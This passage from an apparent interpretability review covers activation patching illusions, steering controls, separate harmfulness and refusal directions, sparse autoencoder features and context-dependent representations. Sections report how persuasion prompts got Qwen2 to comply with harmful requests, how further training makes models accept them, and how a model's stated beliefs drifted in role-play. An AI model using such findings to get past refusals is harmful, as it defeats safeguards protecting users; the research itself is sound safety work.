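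| What is patched | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |
| Along (1, −1)/√2 | (0, 1) | +1 |

The last two effects cancel when the researcher patches everything. Either one alone puts the activation at a point that no input produces.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for this effect in GPT-2 small. They tried to find where the model represents which name came first in the names task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. They searched the multilayer perceptron in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little. Its internal activation has 3,072 coordinates but its output has 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions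 of the activation are disconnected.

The model's preference for the right name serves as the yardstick here, so a patch that scores 100% removes that preference entirely.

| What is patched | Inside layer 8's perceptron | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

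In the perceptron, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues found similar directions even after replacing the perceptron's weights with random numbers. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the name movers' attention was most sensitive to, so the researchers consider it a real representation of name order.

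They found the same problem in GPT2-XL's factual recall. Patching a trained direction could make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. They also showed that this kind of patch is closely related to a method that edits facts by changing a layer's weights. That may explain why such edits can work in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

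### The reply, and what is still in dispute

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, object to the word "illusion" and to the test for it. Their main example is a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had introduced. It turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, which equals x. Both groups agree that (0, 0, 1) is a good direction here and that (1, 1, 0)/√2 is the suspect one. But when Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the good direction, it kept only 20% of its effect, so the test would reject it.

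That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1. Patching along a line normally uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length restores the full effect. Rescaling also restores the full effect for the suspect direction, because in both cases the remainder points along (0, 2, 1), and the output depends only on the component along that direction. Without rescaling, the suspect direction keeps 40% of the effect and so looks better than the good one. The test therefore cannot tell the two directions apart in this network, and Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the activation would swap their roles. They rely instead on the boundaries between real components, such as attention heads and multilayer perceptrons. These components do different work, and such a rotation would have to mix them.

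Wu and colleagues also consider the perceptron result a failure to find anything, because the patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They note that a patch could halve a model's preference without mattering if the two names were already almost equally likely. In GPT-2, however, the right name was initially about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. Roughly halving the logit difference reduces that ratio to about 6, a substantial change even though the answer stays the same. Their reply is more persuasive on factual recall, where Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so training could simply find a direction that produces one answer.

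Later work makes the comparison with the whole activation more precise. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that patching along a direction d of length 1 has approximately the effect

(w·d)(d·Δ)

Here Δ is the difference between the two activations, and w gives the rate at which the output changes with each coordinate. The effects of patching each direction in a full perpendicular set add up to w·Δ, which approximates the effect of patching the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the remaining directions have a combined effect of the opposite sign. For a single pair of inputs, the direction halfway between w and Δ has the largest effect. In the two-coordinate example, w is (0, 1) and Δ is (−2, 0), so the most effective directions are the diagonals. A method that rewards larger effects will tend to find such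 a direction even if the model does not use it.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has the same effect as changing the input. In 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, DAS directions trained in the usual way had a larger effect than changing the input, typically 1.6 to 3 times as large depending on the model. When they trained DAS to match the effect of changing the input instead of rewarding ever larger effects, the directions' effect was typically within 3% of the effect of changing the input.

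Tests earlier in the network covered 18,221 combinations of layer and word position across six small models. Patching the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of them. At 4,300, patching the direction changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with one other position. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of changing the input. Much of the DAS direction's extra effect came through attention, because patching the direction can make the last token attend more to the patched position than patching the whole activation does.

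An excess shows that part of the measured effect came from the choice of direction, but the direction may still be related to the concept. For example, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as real also exceeded its reference, at 140.7% against 123.6%.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret cases where patching one direction changes the behaviour but patching the whole activation does not. Two parts of the activation might both carry the concept and cancel each other, so that patching one of them reveals structure that patching the whole activation hides. Makelov and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common, and the result with random weights supports their view. Wu and colleagues see latent causal structure worth discovering. The whole-activation result matters more for deciding whether a behaviour normally depends on a representation,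 because later layers receive the combined effect. A dormant route may still be useful for controlling a model.

### Strong steering and its controls

Patching takes its values from real inputs, but a researcher can make a steering vector any length. In the toy model with two copies of a concept, controlling the output took such a long step along the probe's direction that it pushed the unused copy far outside its normal range. A model's response to such an activation may reveal little about how it handles ordinary ones. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses changed linearly with dose only between −1 and 1, and levelled off beyond that range. It therefore helps to report the length of a steering step as a multiple of the normal gap between the two class averages.

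The usual control is to steer along random directions, using vectors of the same length. If these change the behaviour as much as the original vector did, the original effect may come from general disruption. The hazard concepts in the study of medical messages failed a test of this kind. But this is a weak control, because most directions have little influence on the output.

A stricter control matches the size of both the intervention and its effect on the output. Gong and colleagues used a similar control for ablation, to check that the backup heads respond specifically to the loss of the name movers. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and total change to the output. Their method distinguished backups from other heads with an AUROC of 94% when they removed the name movers, but only 40%, no better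 than guessing, when they removed the matched sets.

Neither control rules out a dormant direction. In the two-coordinate example, steering along (0, 1) changes the output more than steering along almost any random direction of the same length, and the effect is specific to that direction. But c never appears along that direction. Detecting a dormant direction requires checking whether activations along it vary with the concept on ordinary inputs.

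### An order of tests

These problems suggest an order for testing one candidate representation, starting with the least intrusive test:

1. **Decode the concept.** Success on new examples, with the checks for confounds described earlier, shows only that the information is available. Failure may mean that the probe is too simple or is in the wrong place. The next tests should cover the difference in means as well as the probe's direction.

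2. **Ablate the candidate.** The replacement value should lie midway between the two classes, because zero may be far outside their range. If the behaviour changes more than under a matched control, it probably depends on something that the ablation removed. If it doesn't change, the candidate may be unused, or other components may have compensated. Probing later layers again shows whether the concept has returned.

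3. **Patch the candidate, then the whole activation at the same place.** The two inputs should differ only in the concept.
   - If both patches move the output the same way and by similar amounts, the candidate probably carries the concept in normal operation.
   - If only the candidate works, the patch may have opened a dormant route.
   - If only the whole activation works, the behaviour uses the concept in another direction or in several dimensions.
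   - If neither works, other positions may hold enough of the concept to preserve the answer, and the researcher should patch them together.

4. **Block the alternatives.** This means repeating the ablation while holding any components that responded at their original values, or while erasing the concept wherever it returned. If the behaviour now fails, the researcher should also block the alternatives alone. If that causes little damage, the candidate was supporting the behaviour and compensation had hidden this. If it causes just as much damage, the alternatives were doing the work. If nothing fails even when every known alternative is blocked, the behaviour probably does not depend on the candidate, though an undiscovered backup is always possible.

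5. **Repeat the intervention on other behaviours.** If it changes one behaviour but not another, the two may depend on different representations, provided that the second test was sensitive enough to detect an effect. If it changes everything, including unrelated tasks, it may simply have damaged the model.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Fabien of SaferAI described training a direction in GPT-J so that patching along it would change a sentence's gender. Patching also worked on harder sentences and on French ones, although all the training sentences were in English. However, Fabien reported in a later edit that ablating the direction did not consistently reduce gender bias on standard tests.

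## Separate representations for recognising and for acting

Two directions can have the same effect on one behaviour and different effects on another. Some of the clearest examples come from models that seem to use one internal state to recognise something in the input and another to respond to it. To refuse harmful requests, a model needs a way to recognise that a request is harmful and a way to produce a refusal. Steering along a direction for either could make the model refuse more often.

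### An early case: reading and controlling a model of the user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a chat interface for the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The interface displayed the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, as inferred from the model's activations. Users could also change these readings, which steered the model's replies.

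The researchers trained two sets of linear probes on conversations that language models had written while playing users of each type. For the "reading" probes, they added an unfinished sentence from the chatbot, such as "I think the age of this user is", and used the activation at its last token. For the "control" probes, they used the activation at the last token of the user's final message, just before the model answers.

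They then steered the model with each set on 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question, they generated two answers steered towards opposite values, such as "adolescent" and "older adult". GPT-4 then had to tell which answer was which, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Attribute | Accuracy, reading probes | Accuracy, control probes | Steering success, reading probes | Steering success, control probes |
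|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

For every attribute, the reading probes were slightly more accurate but the control probes were better for steering. Across all 120 questions, steering succeeded 117 times with the control probes and 105 times with the reading probes. The control probes also changed the replies more thoroughly. When the researchers steered towards a wealthy user, both sets made the model recommend luxury cars, but only the control probes made its greeting more formal.

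This is weak evidence for two representations of the user. Both sets of probes steered well, so neither had found a representation that the model doesn't use. The researchers also steered at the last token of the prompt, which matched the control probes' training conditions more closely than the reading probes'. Chen and colleagues offer two explanations that are compatible with a single representation. The control probes had learned from activations for many different tasks, and steering along the reading probes' directions seemed to push activations outside their normal range.

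### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, made a stronger case by testing two directions on two behaviours. They studied chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. In these models, a few template tokens follow the user's instruction to mark the end of the user's turn. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. The model can access the complete instruction at both positions, so any difference must come from how it processes the instruction.

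A well-behaved model refuses harmful instructions and accepts harmless ones, which makes it hard to tell whether an activation reflects harmfulness or refusal. The researchers therefore looked at the model's mistakes, which were harmful instructions it accepted and harmless ones it refused. At each position, they checked whether the activations for each kind of mistake were closer to the cluster of refused harmful instructions or the cluster of accepted harmless ones.

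| Mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the instruction | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless instruction, refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Activations at the end of the instruction clustered by harmfulness, and those at the end of the prompt clustered by the model's response. The researchers also checked the other template tokens and the tokens just before them. The last token of the instruction was the only position where activations for both kinds of mistake clustered by harmfulness in all the models.

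Zhao and colleagues point out that the clusters at the end of the prompt might still reflect harmfulness if the model sometimes misjudged harmfulness at that point. The harmful instructions it accepted would then be ones it had come to treat as harmless.

To test this, they took the harmfulness direction from the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions at the end of the instruction, and the refusal direction from activations at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of around 0.1, which alone is weak evidence of two representations. Steering along either direction made all three models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates could not distinguish the two directions either.

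The researchers therefore asked the steered models to judge instructions instead of following them. After each instruction, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual pairing, because a harmful instruction now calls for a word that normally goes with acceptance, while a harmless one calls for a word that normally goes with refusal. The slides by Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two instructions:

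| Instruction | Answer without steering | Answer after changing the harmfulness direction | Answer after adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgment, whereas the refusal direction produces refusals and generally doesn't change the judgment. The cake example supports the claim about the harmfulness direction better than the claim about the refusal direction. "No" was already the right answer, and the refusal direction seems to promote words like "No", so the model would probably have answered "No" even if its judgment had changed.

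The bomb example is more informative. Adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", which in this test means that the instruction could not cause harm. If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely. The simplest explanation is that it promotes words associated with refusing. If so, the test can't show whether the model's judgment stayed the same, because steering may have changed the answer word directly. Answer words unrelated to refusal, such as "red" and "blue", would make a better test. If steering along the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment, the model should still answer both questions correctly.

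### One concept or two?

The refusal direction does not appear to be a second representation of harmfulness. If it were, activations along it should vary with harmfulness even when the model's response stays the same. But in the clusters at the end of the prompt, accepted harmful instructions lay closer to accepted harmless ones than to refused harmful ones. Models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as when they lack necessary information.

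It therefore makes more sense to treat harmfulness, a property of the request, and refusal, a property of the reply, as two related concepts. They are causally linked, since steering towards harmfulness makes the model refuse.

The separation may be incomplete. Most refused instructions are harmful and most accepted ones are not, so the refusal direction could contain some information about harmfulness as well as the decision to refuse.

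Further training can also make a model accept harmful instructions while hardly changing its internal representation of harmfulness, as Zhao and colleagues found. They also found that harmfulness directions could vary between risk categories, while refusal directions were more consistent. Both findings are easier to explain if the model represents many kinds of harm but has a more general way of refusing.

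The researchers built a detector, Latent Guard, from the harmfulness clusters. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. On harmful requests that used persuasion to get Qwen2 to comply, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard. This was one of Latent Guard's best results, and the two performed similarly on some other kinds of request. The persuasion result shows that Qwen2's activations often carried information about harmfulness even when its response did not reflect it.

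If harmfulness and refusal are represented separately but linked, strengthening the link should make refusals more reliable. *HARC* (2026) takes this approach. It locates the directions for harmfulness and refusal in models from five families, then trains the models to couple the two more closely, both while processing the prompt and while writing the response. The paper reports a better balance of safety, capability and usability than six existing methods, without an increase in needless refusals. If the model instead computed harmfulness twice and got the second result wrong, the natural remedy would be to improve the second computation.

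### Features that detect a word and features that produce it

Researchers can use sparse autoencoder features to look for this division across thousands of concepts at once. Each feature responds to something in the input and promotes something in the output, but the two need not match. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates on sentences about competition in business and finance but promotes the concept of war. Phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two concepts.

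Researchers usually label a feature by showing another language model the texts that most strongly activate the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared this with two ways of labelling a feature by its effects. The first multiplies the feature's output vector by the model's output weights to find the tokens the feature would directly promote. The second amplifies the feature while the model processes random snippets of text and records which tokens' logits change most.

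They scored each description in two ways:

- **Input test.** A language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more strongly on average.
- **Output test.** The researchers amplify the feature and, separately, two random ones, and collect the text that the model writes each time. A language model then has to pick the set of texts that matches the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

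The texts that activate a feature only partly indicate how it affects the model's output. For residual-stream features in Gemma 2 2B, descriptions based on activating texts passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% and 54.9% for the two output-based methods. Descriptions based on activating texts generally did better on the input test. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

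The researchers also compared the descriptions of 100 features by hand. The input and output descriptions were similar for 41%. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input one, and for another 23%, the two covered different aspects that made sense together, as with business and war. For the remaining 13%, the two descriptions had no clear relation. The sample included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so it may not be typical of features in general.

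In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) score each feature for each role. They first list the 20 tokens that the feature's written vector promotes most. For the input score, they take up to 100 texts that activate the feature strongly and find the token in each text where the feature is most active. The score is the share of these tokens that appear in the list of 20.

For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model processes a neutral prompt, "In my experience,". They then take the token from the list that ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next token. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens, they calculate

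(1 − r/V) × p

The output score is the change in this value when the feature is amplified. A token with an appreciable probability ranks near the top, so the score is roughly the increase in the probability of the best token on the list.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in all. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

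One early feature responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately did not make the model write "primary", and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". A later feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

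The model may still use the "primary" feature despite its low output score. Amplifying the feature seems to make the model continue as if it had just read "primary", and "school" is a natural next word. The few features that scored high on both measures often behaved similarly. A feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses", and one for "long" made it write "term". These features represent a word that has just occurred, and later layers use that information to predict what follows. Likewise, the "hair" feature must respond to something in the text despite its input score of zero, but it is most active on a token other than "hair".

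### Choosing features for steering

Arad and colleagues' scores help explain why *AXBENCH* found that choosing features by how well they detected a concept did not improve steering. In their first steering test, they counted how often words from a feature's list appeared in short steered texts. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Features from later layers averaged about 0.8, so selecting features by output score worked better than selecting them by layer. But this test partly repeats the measurement behind the output score, since both depend on whether amplifying a feature makes the same 20 tokens more likely.

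The researchers also used *AXBENCH*'s own steering test on Gemma 2 9B. This test provides better evidence because it does not use the list of tokens.

| Method | Steering score, layer 20 | Steering score, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features, as *AXBENCH* reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| The same features, tested again by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
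| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement over the scores that *AXBENCH* reported. Compared with their own repeat of the test, however, choosing features by output score raised the result by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filter also discards features without replacing them, so its average leaves out the concepts whose features failed, while the averages for ReFT-r1 and prompting include every concept. The result shows that the output score can predict which features will steer well, but it doesn't give a way to steer towards the discarded concepts.

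Those concepts may have other usable features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering it. In that paper, features whose directions were similar to a probe's tended to steer about equally well. The paper suggests that feature splitting may have divided one useful direction among several features, so a method that picks only the top few misses some of them.

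### "Say X" features in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. They trained 30 million features to stand in for the neurons in the model's multilayer perceptrons. They could then trace, for a given prompt, which features promoted which others and, eventually, the output. Since the tracing uses a simplified copy of the model, they checked the results by changing the same features in the original.

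One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The researchers found a group of features for the concept "capital" and another, which they labelled "say a capital", that promotes the names of capital cities. One path to the answer ran from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin", and another ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin".

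Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named the capital of a different state. With "say a capital" suppressed, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" ones changed the answer to "Sacramento".

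The "capital" features therefore affect the answer through the "say a capital" features. A model can have separate representations for recognising and responding without a gap between what it encodes and what it does. Such a gap appears only if the link between the two representations fails or something else overrides it.

Some features seem to serve for both recognising and acting. When Claude wrote rhyming couplets, features for possible rhymes were active before it began the second line. One of these features, for "green", also responded to the word "green" in ordinary text. The researchers could influence the last word of a line by adding this feature before the line began and suppressing the features for the word Claude had planned.

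These examples show that separate features can exist in a large commercial model, but not how common such features are. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes. They also grouped and labelled the features by hand.

Lindsey and colleagues found a longer chain of features for refusals. Features for particular dangers, such as software backdoors, responded mostly to ordinary text like that used in pretraining, the first stage of training. These fed into features that responded to many kinds of harmful request in conversations, and those features promoted refusal. The researchers suggest that the model learns about different kinds of harm in pretraining, and that later training connects them to a general representation of harmful requests and then to refusal.

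They support this with the finding that very few of the features trained only on pretraining text were for refusal. That is weak evidence about when the model learned to refuse, because such text may contain few refusals for the features to capture. But the chain would explain why Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. It also suggests that "harmfulness" may cover two things, a dangerous subject and a request for help with it. A novel about a poisoning has a dangerous subject but doesn't ask for help with one, and a direction calculated only from harmful and harmless instructions could mix the two.

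## Representations that change with wording, language or conversation

A direction that controls a behaviour in one setting may have no effect in another. Shafran and Geva's measurements already suggested this, since the direction that best promoted a concept changed between contexts. The model may represent the concept separately for each prompt format, language or conversation, in which case researchers have to find the representations one by one. Alternatively, it may use one representation throughout but mix it with information about the setting, which researchers can subtract.

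### Function vectors and concept vectors

When a prompt contains worked examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a language model can infer the task and answer "dirty". A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the few attention heads that contribute most to this ability. Adding it to the activations on another prompt can make the model perform the same task. Because this works on varied prompts, researchers have often treated the function vector as the model's representation of the concept behind the task, here "antonym".

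Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this idea in two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models. They used seven concepts, including cause and effect, antonyms, synonyms and plurals. Each appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used 50 prompts for each combination of concept and format, or 1,050 in total.

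They ranked every attention head in two ways. To find heads that affect the answer, they scrambled the examples so the pairs no longer shared a relation, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of "dirty" rose. The heads with the largest average effect form the function vector.

To find heads that represent a concept the same way in every format, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between each head's outputs for every pair of prompts. They then correlated these similarities with a table containing 1 for pairs that shared a concept and 0 for other pairs. A head scores highly if, for example, its outputs for antonym prompts resemble each other across formats. The researchers summed the outputs of the top-scoring heads to get what they call a concept vector.

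The two rankings placed different heads at the top, though in similar layers. The chance figure in this table is 100 × 100 divided by the number of heads in the model.

| Model | Shared by both top 5s | Shared by both top 20s | Shared by both top 100s | Expected by chance in top 100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
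| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The top heads are distinct, but the longer lists overlap about three times as much as expected by chance, and more in Qwen 2.5 72B. The two properties are therefore related.

Opiełka and colleagues also patched attention heads from one prompt format into another in Llama 3.1 70B. In all six combinations of formats, the five most effective heads included at least one of the original function-vector heads and none of the concept-vector heads. The evidence is weak for multiple-choice answers, where patching from open-ended prompts raised the right answer's probability by at most 2 percentage points, compared with 12 to 41 points in the other four combinations. They also patched heads one at a time, so heads that matter only in combination would have scored near zero.

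### Why function vectors differ between formats

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of prompt, open-ended or multiple-choice. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular across the two types. Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, although those from the same type of prompt still had an average similarity of 0.55.

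Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format". The vectors still grouped by format when the researchers asked for the chosen word instead of its letter, so letter answers alone don't explain the difference between formats. The use of different heads for each format doesn't explain it either. Three heads ranked in the top ten for every format, and their outputs for the same concept were also nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

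The angles alone can't establish this. Suppose a function vector is the sum of a format part and a perpendicular concept part, with the format part making up 90% of its squared length. Different concepts in one format would have a cosine similarity of 0.90. If the two format parts were perpendicular, the same concept in two formats would have a similarity of only 0.10, even though the concept parts were identical. Subtracting each format's average vector would show whether the concept parts match.

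### Steering within and across formats

Steering shows more directly what the vectors contain. The researchers wrote prompts that mixed three antonym examples with two English-to-French translations and ended with a new word. The models tended to translate this word, and the researchers tried to steer them towards its antonym. For "salty", before steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the largest increases in probability, in percentage points.

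| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple-choice English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", two French words for "sweet", so the French function vector carried both the antonym concept and a push towards French. Function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the model towards French almost as strongly, so this push seems to come from a general signal for translation or foreign languages. The multiple-choice vector mostly promoted the bracket that comes before an answer letter.

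The researchers chose their steering settings using antonym prompts, so this example may be favourable. Averages over 100 prompts per concept showed a similar pattern. Function vectors generally had the larger effect when the steered prompt had the same format as the prompts they came from, but often lost it when the formats differed, especially when they came from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects. Concept vectors from English prompts also promoted Spanish antonyms in Spanish prompts, which suggests that they encode the relation and that the context determines the language.

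Concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the concept. They seem to strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests, whereas function vectors can introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues offer two explanations: the concept heads may detect the task and the function heads carry it out, much like the "capital" and "say a capital" features in Claude, or the concept heads may be a backup that the model rarely needs. Ablating all the concept heads together would help to distinguish these explanations, because the function heads' outputs should weaken only if the function heads depend on the concept heads.

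### Encodings tied to a word's role

BERT encodes grammatical number separately for nouns and verbs, an early example of representations that depend on the setting. Lasri and colleagues (2022) also compared its encodings for visible and masked verbs. The encodings differed in the first few layers but lined up closely from layer 6 onwards, where they depended on the word's grammatical role and not on whether it was masked.

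BERT passes grammatical number from its encoding of the noun to its encoding of the verb, but models can fail when two representations have no such link. A language model trained on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often cannot name Mary Stone's husband, a failure known as the reversal curse. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, conjecture that the model uses one representation of a person when it reads about them as the subject and another when it predicts them as the object. The first forms in the lower layers and the second in the upper layers. If the two are not linked, learning to predict Mary Stone's name adds little to what the model can recall when it reads her name.

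They tested this by training small transformers on invented facts. The training data included both directions of the facts about one group of people but only one direction for a second group, and they tested the models on the missing direction. When each person had a single learned vector, the models scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a measure where 1 means the right answer always ranks first. Accuracy was 0% when each person had a two-token name.

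Wang and Sun then trained models to predict the object's internal representation instead of its name. The same layers that read names produced this representation, so the two roles shared one form. This restored much of the ability to reverse facts, but less so in deeper models and when more people shared part of a name. They attribute the remaining difficulty to interference during training. If two names produce hidden activations α and β, a training step of size η changes the first person's representation by

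−η(α·α)g₁ − η(α·β)g₂

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for the two people. The second term changes one person's representation because of an error about the other, and it grows as their activations overlap. A special memory layer that removed the overlap improved the results, but it did not help a standard transformer that lacked the shared form.

A model can also learn to reverse facts without forming a single representation shared by both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models to fill in hidden parts of facts. On facts about fictional celebrities, reversal accuracy reached 86.4% for a BERT model and 45.0% for Gemma 3 4B, while ordinary training left it near zero. Accuracy fell to 0% if the training never hid the entity that the reversed question asked for. Activations for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, and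 linear probing revealed no consistent shift from one to the other.

Coda-Forno and colleagues take this as evidence that the models store the two directions separately. However, they compared activations just before the model gave two different answers, and those activations could be far apart even if both answers drew on one stored fact. The dependence on what was hidden during training is stronger evidence, because a model that stored a single reversible fact should not need to be trained to predict both ends of it.

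### Structure learned from a prompt

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation "inert" in a context if it can be decoded there but the model doesn't use it. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid and showed models a random walk across it, one word per step. After enough steps, words from neighbouring squares had similar activations, so the activations reflected the grid's layout.

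The models reliably gave a valid next word when they continued the walk immediately. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message, which put a few formatting tokens before the answer. Their activations reflected the grid about equally well in both cases.

In a second task, models saw examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and had to apply it to a new word. Open-weight Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models scored only about 40% on a four-by-four grid. For a one-step rule, guessing any neighbour seen in the walk would score 33%. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main obstacle. The reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, since replaced by newer ones, did better when the words lay along a line but failed on grids.

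In the second result, the same words' activations reflected the grid less well in the rule examples than in the walk. The model may have failed partly because the representation did not carry over to the rule examples, where it was needed, so "inert" may not be quite the right description.

### Factuality readings that reverse during a conversation

The setting can also change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, each paired once with "yes" and once with "no". They trained a probe on the activation at the answer to separate right answers from wrong ones. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one. A negative difference means that the probe scored the wrong answer higher.

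The total became negative after a short exchange in which the user declared "opposite day" and the model gave two false answers. The probe might have learned which answer the model was expected to give, so the researchers trained a new one on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts. Its readings also reversed during two longer conversations, one about whether the model was conscious and one in which it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. They reversed for questions about the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for general science questions.

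The model's answers also changed, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general science. The probed direction may therefore represent what the current speaker would assert, in which case its meaning stayed the same while the speaker's position changed. Two other results fit this interpretation. The probe's readings switched back and forth with the model's role when it played both sides of an argument about its consciousness, and they moved much less after stories that were clearly fictional. Training a probe on opposite-day prompts teaches it to ignore that one reversal, but not role-play in general. A probe trained on many role-play conversations might find a more stable representation of the truth, if the model has one.

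The researchers also steered the model just before it answered, using a direction that made "yes" more likely in an empty conversation. The same direction still made "yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation, but it made "no" more likely after the chakras conversation. A change in the speaker's position cannot easily explain this reversal, because the direction itself had the opposite effect. The factuality probe used a different direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model's answers depended on the probe's direction.

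### Steering the output language

A model's output language provides a cleaner test because it is easy to measure. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) collected activations from seven models on translated sentence pairs. At each layer, Srivastav identified the main directions along which the activations varied and chose the one that best separated the two languages.

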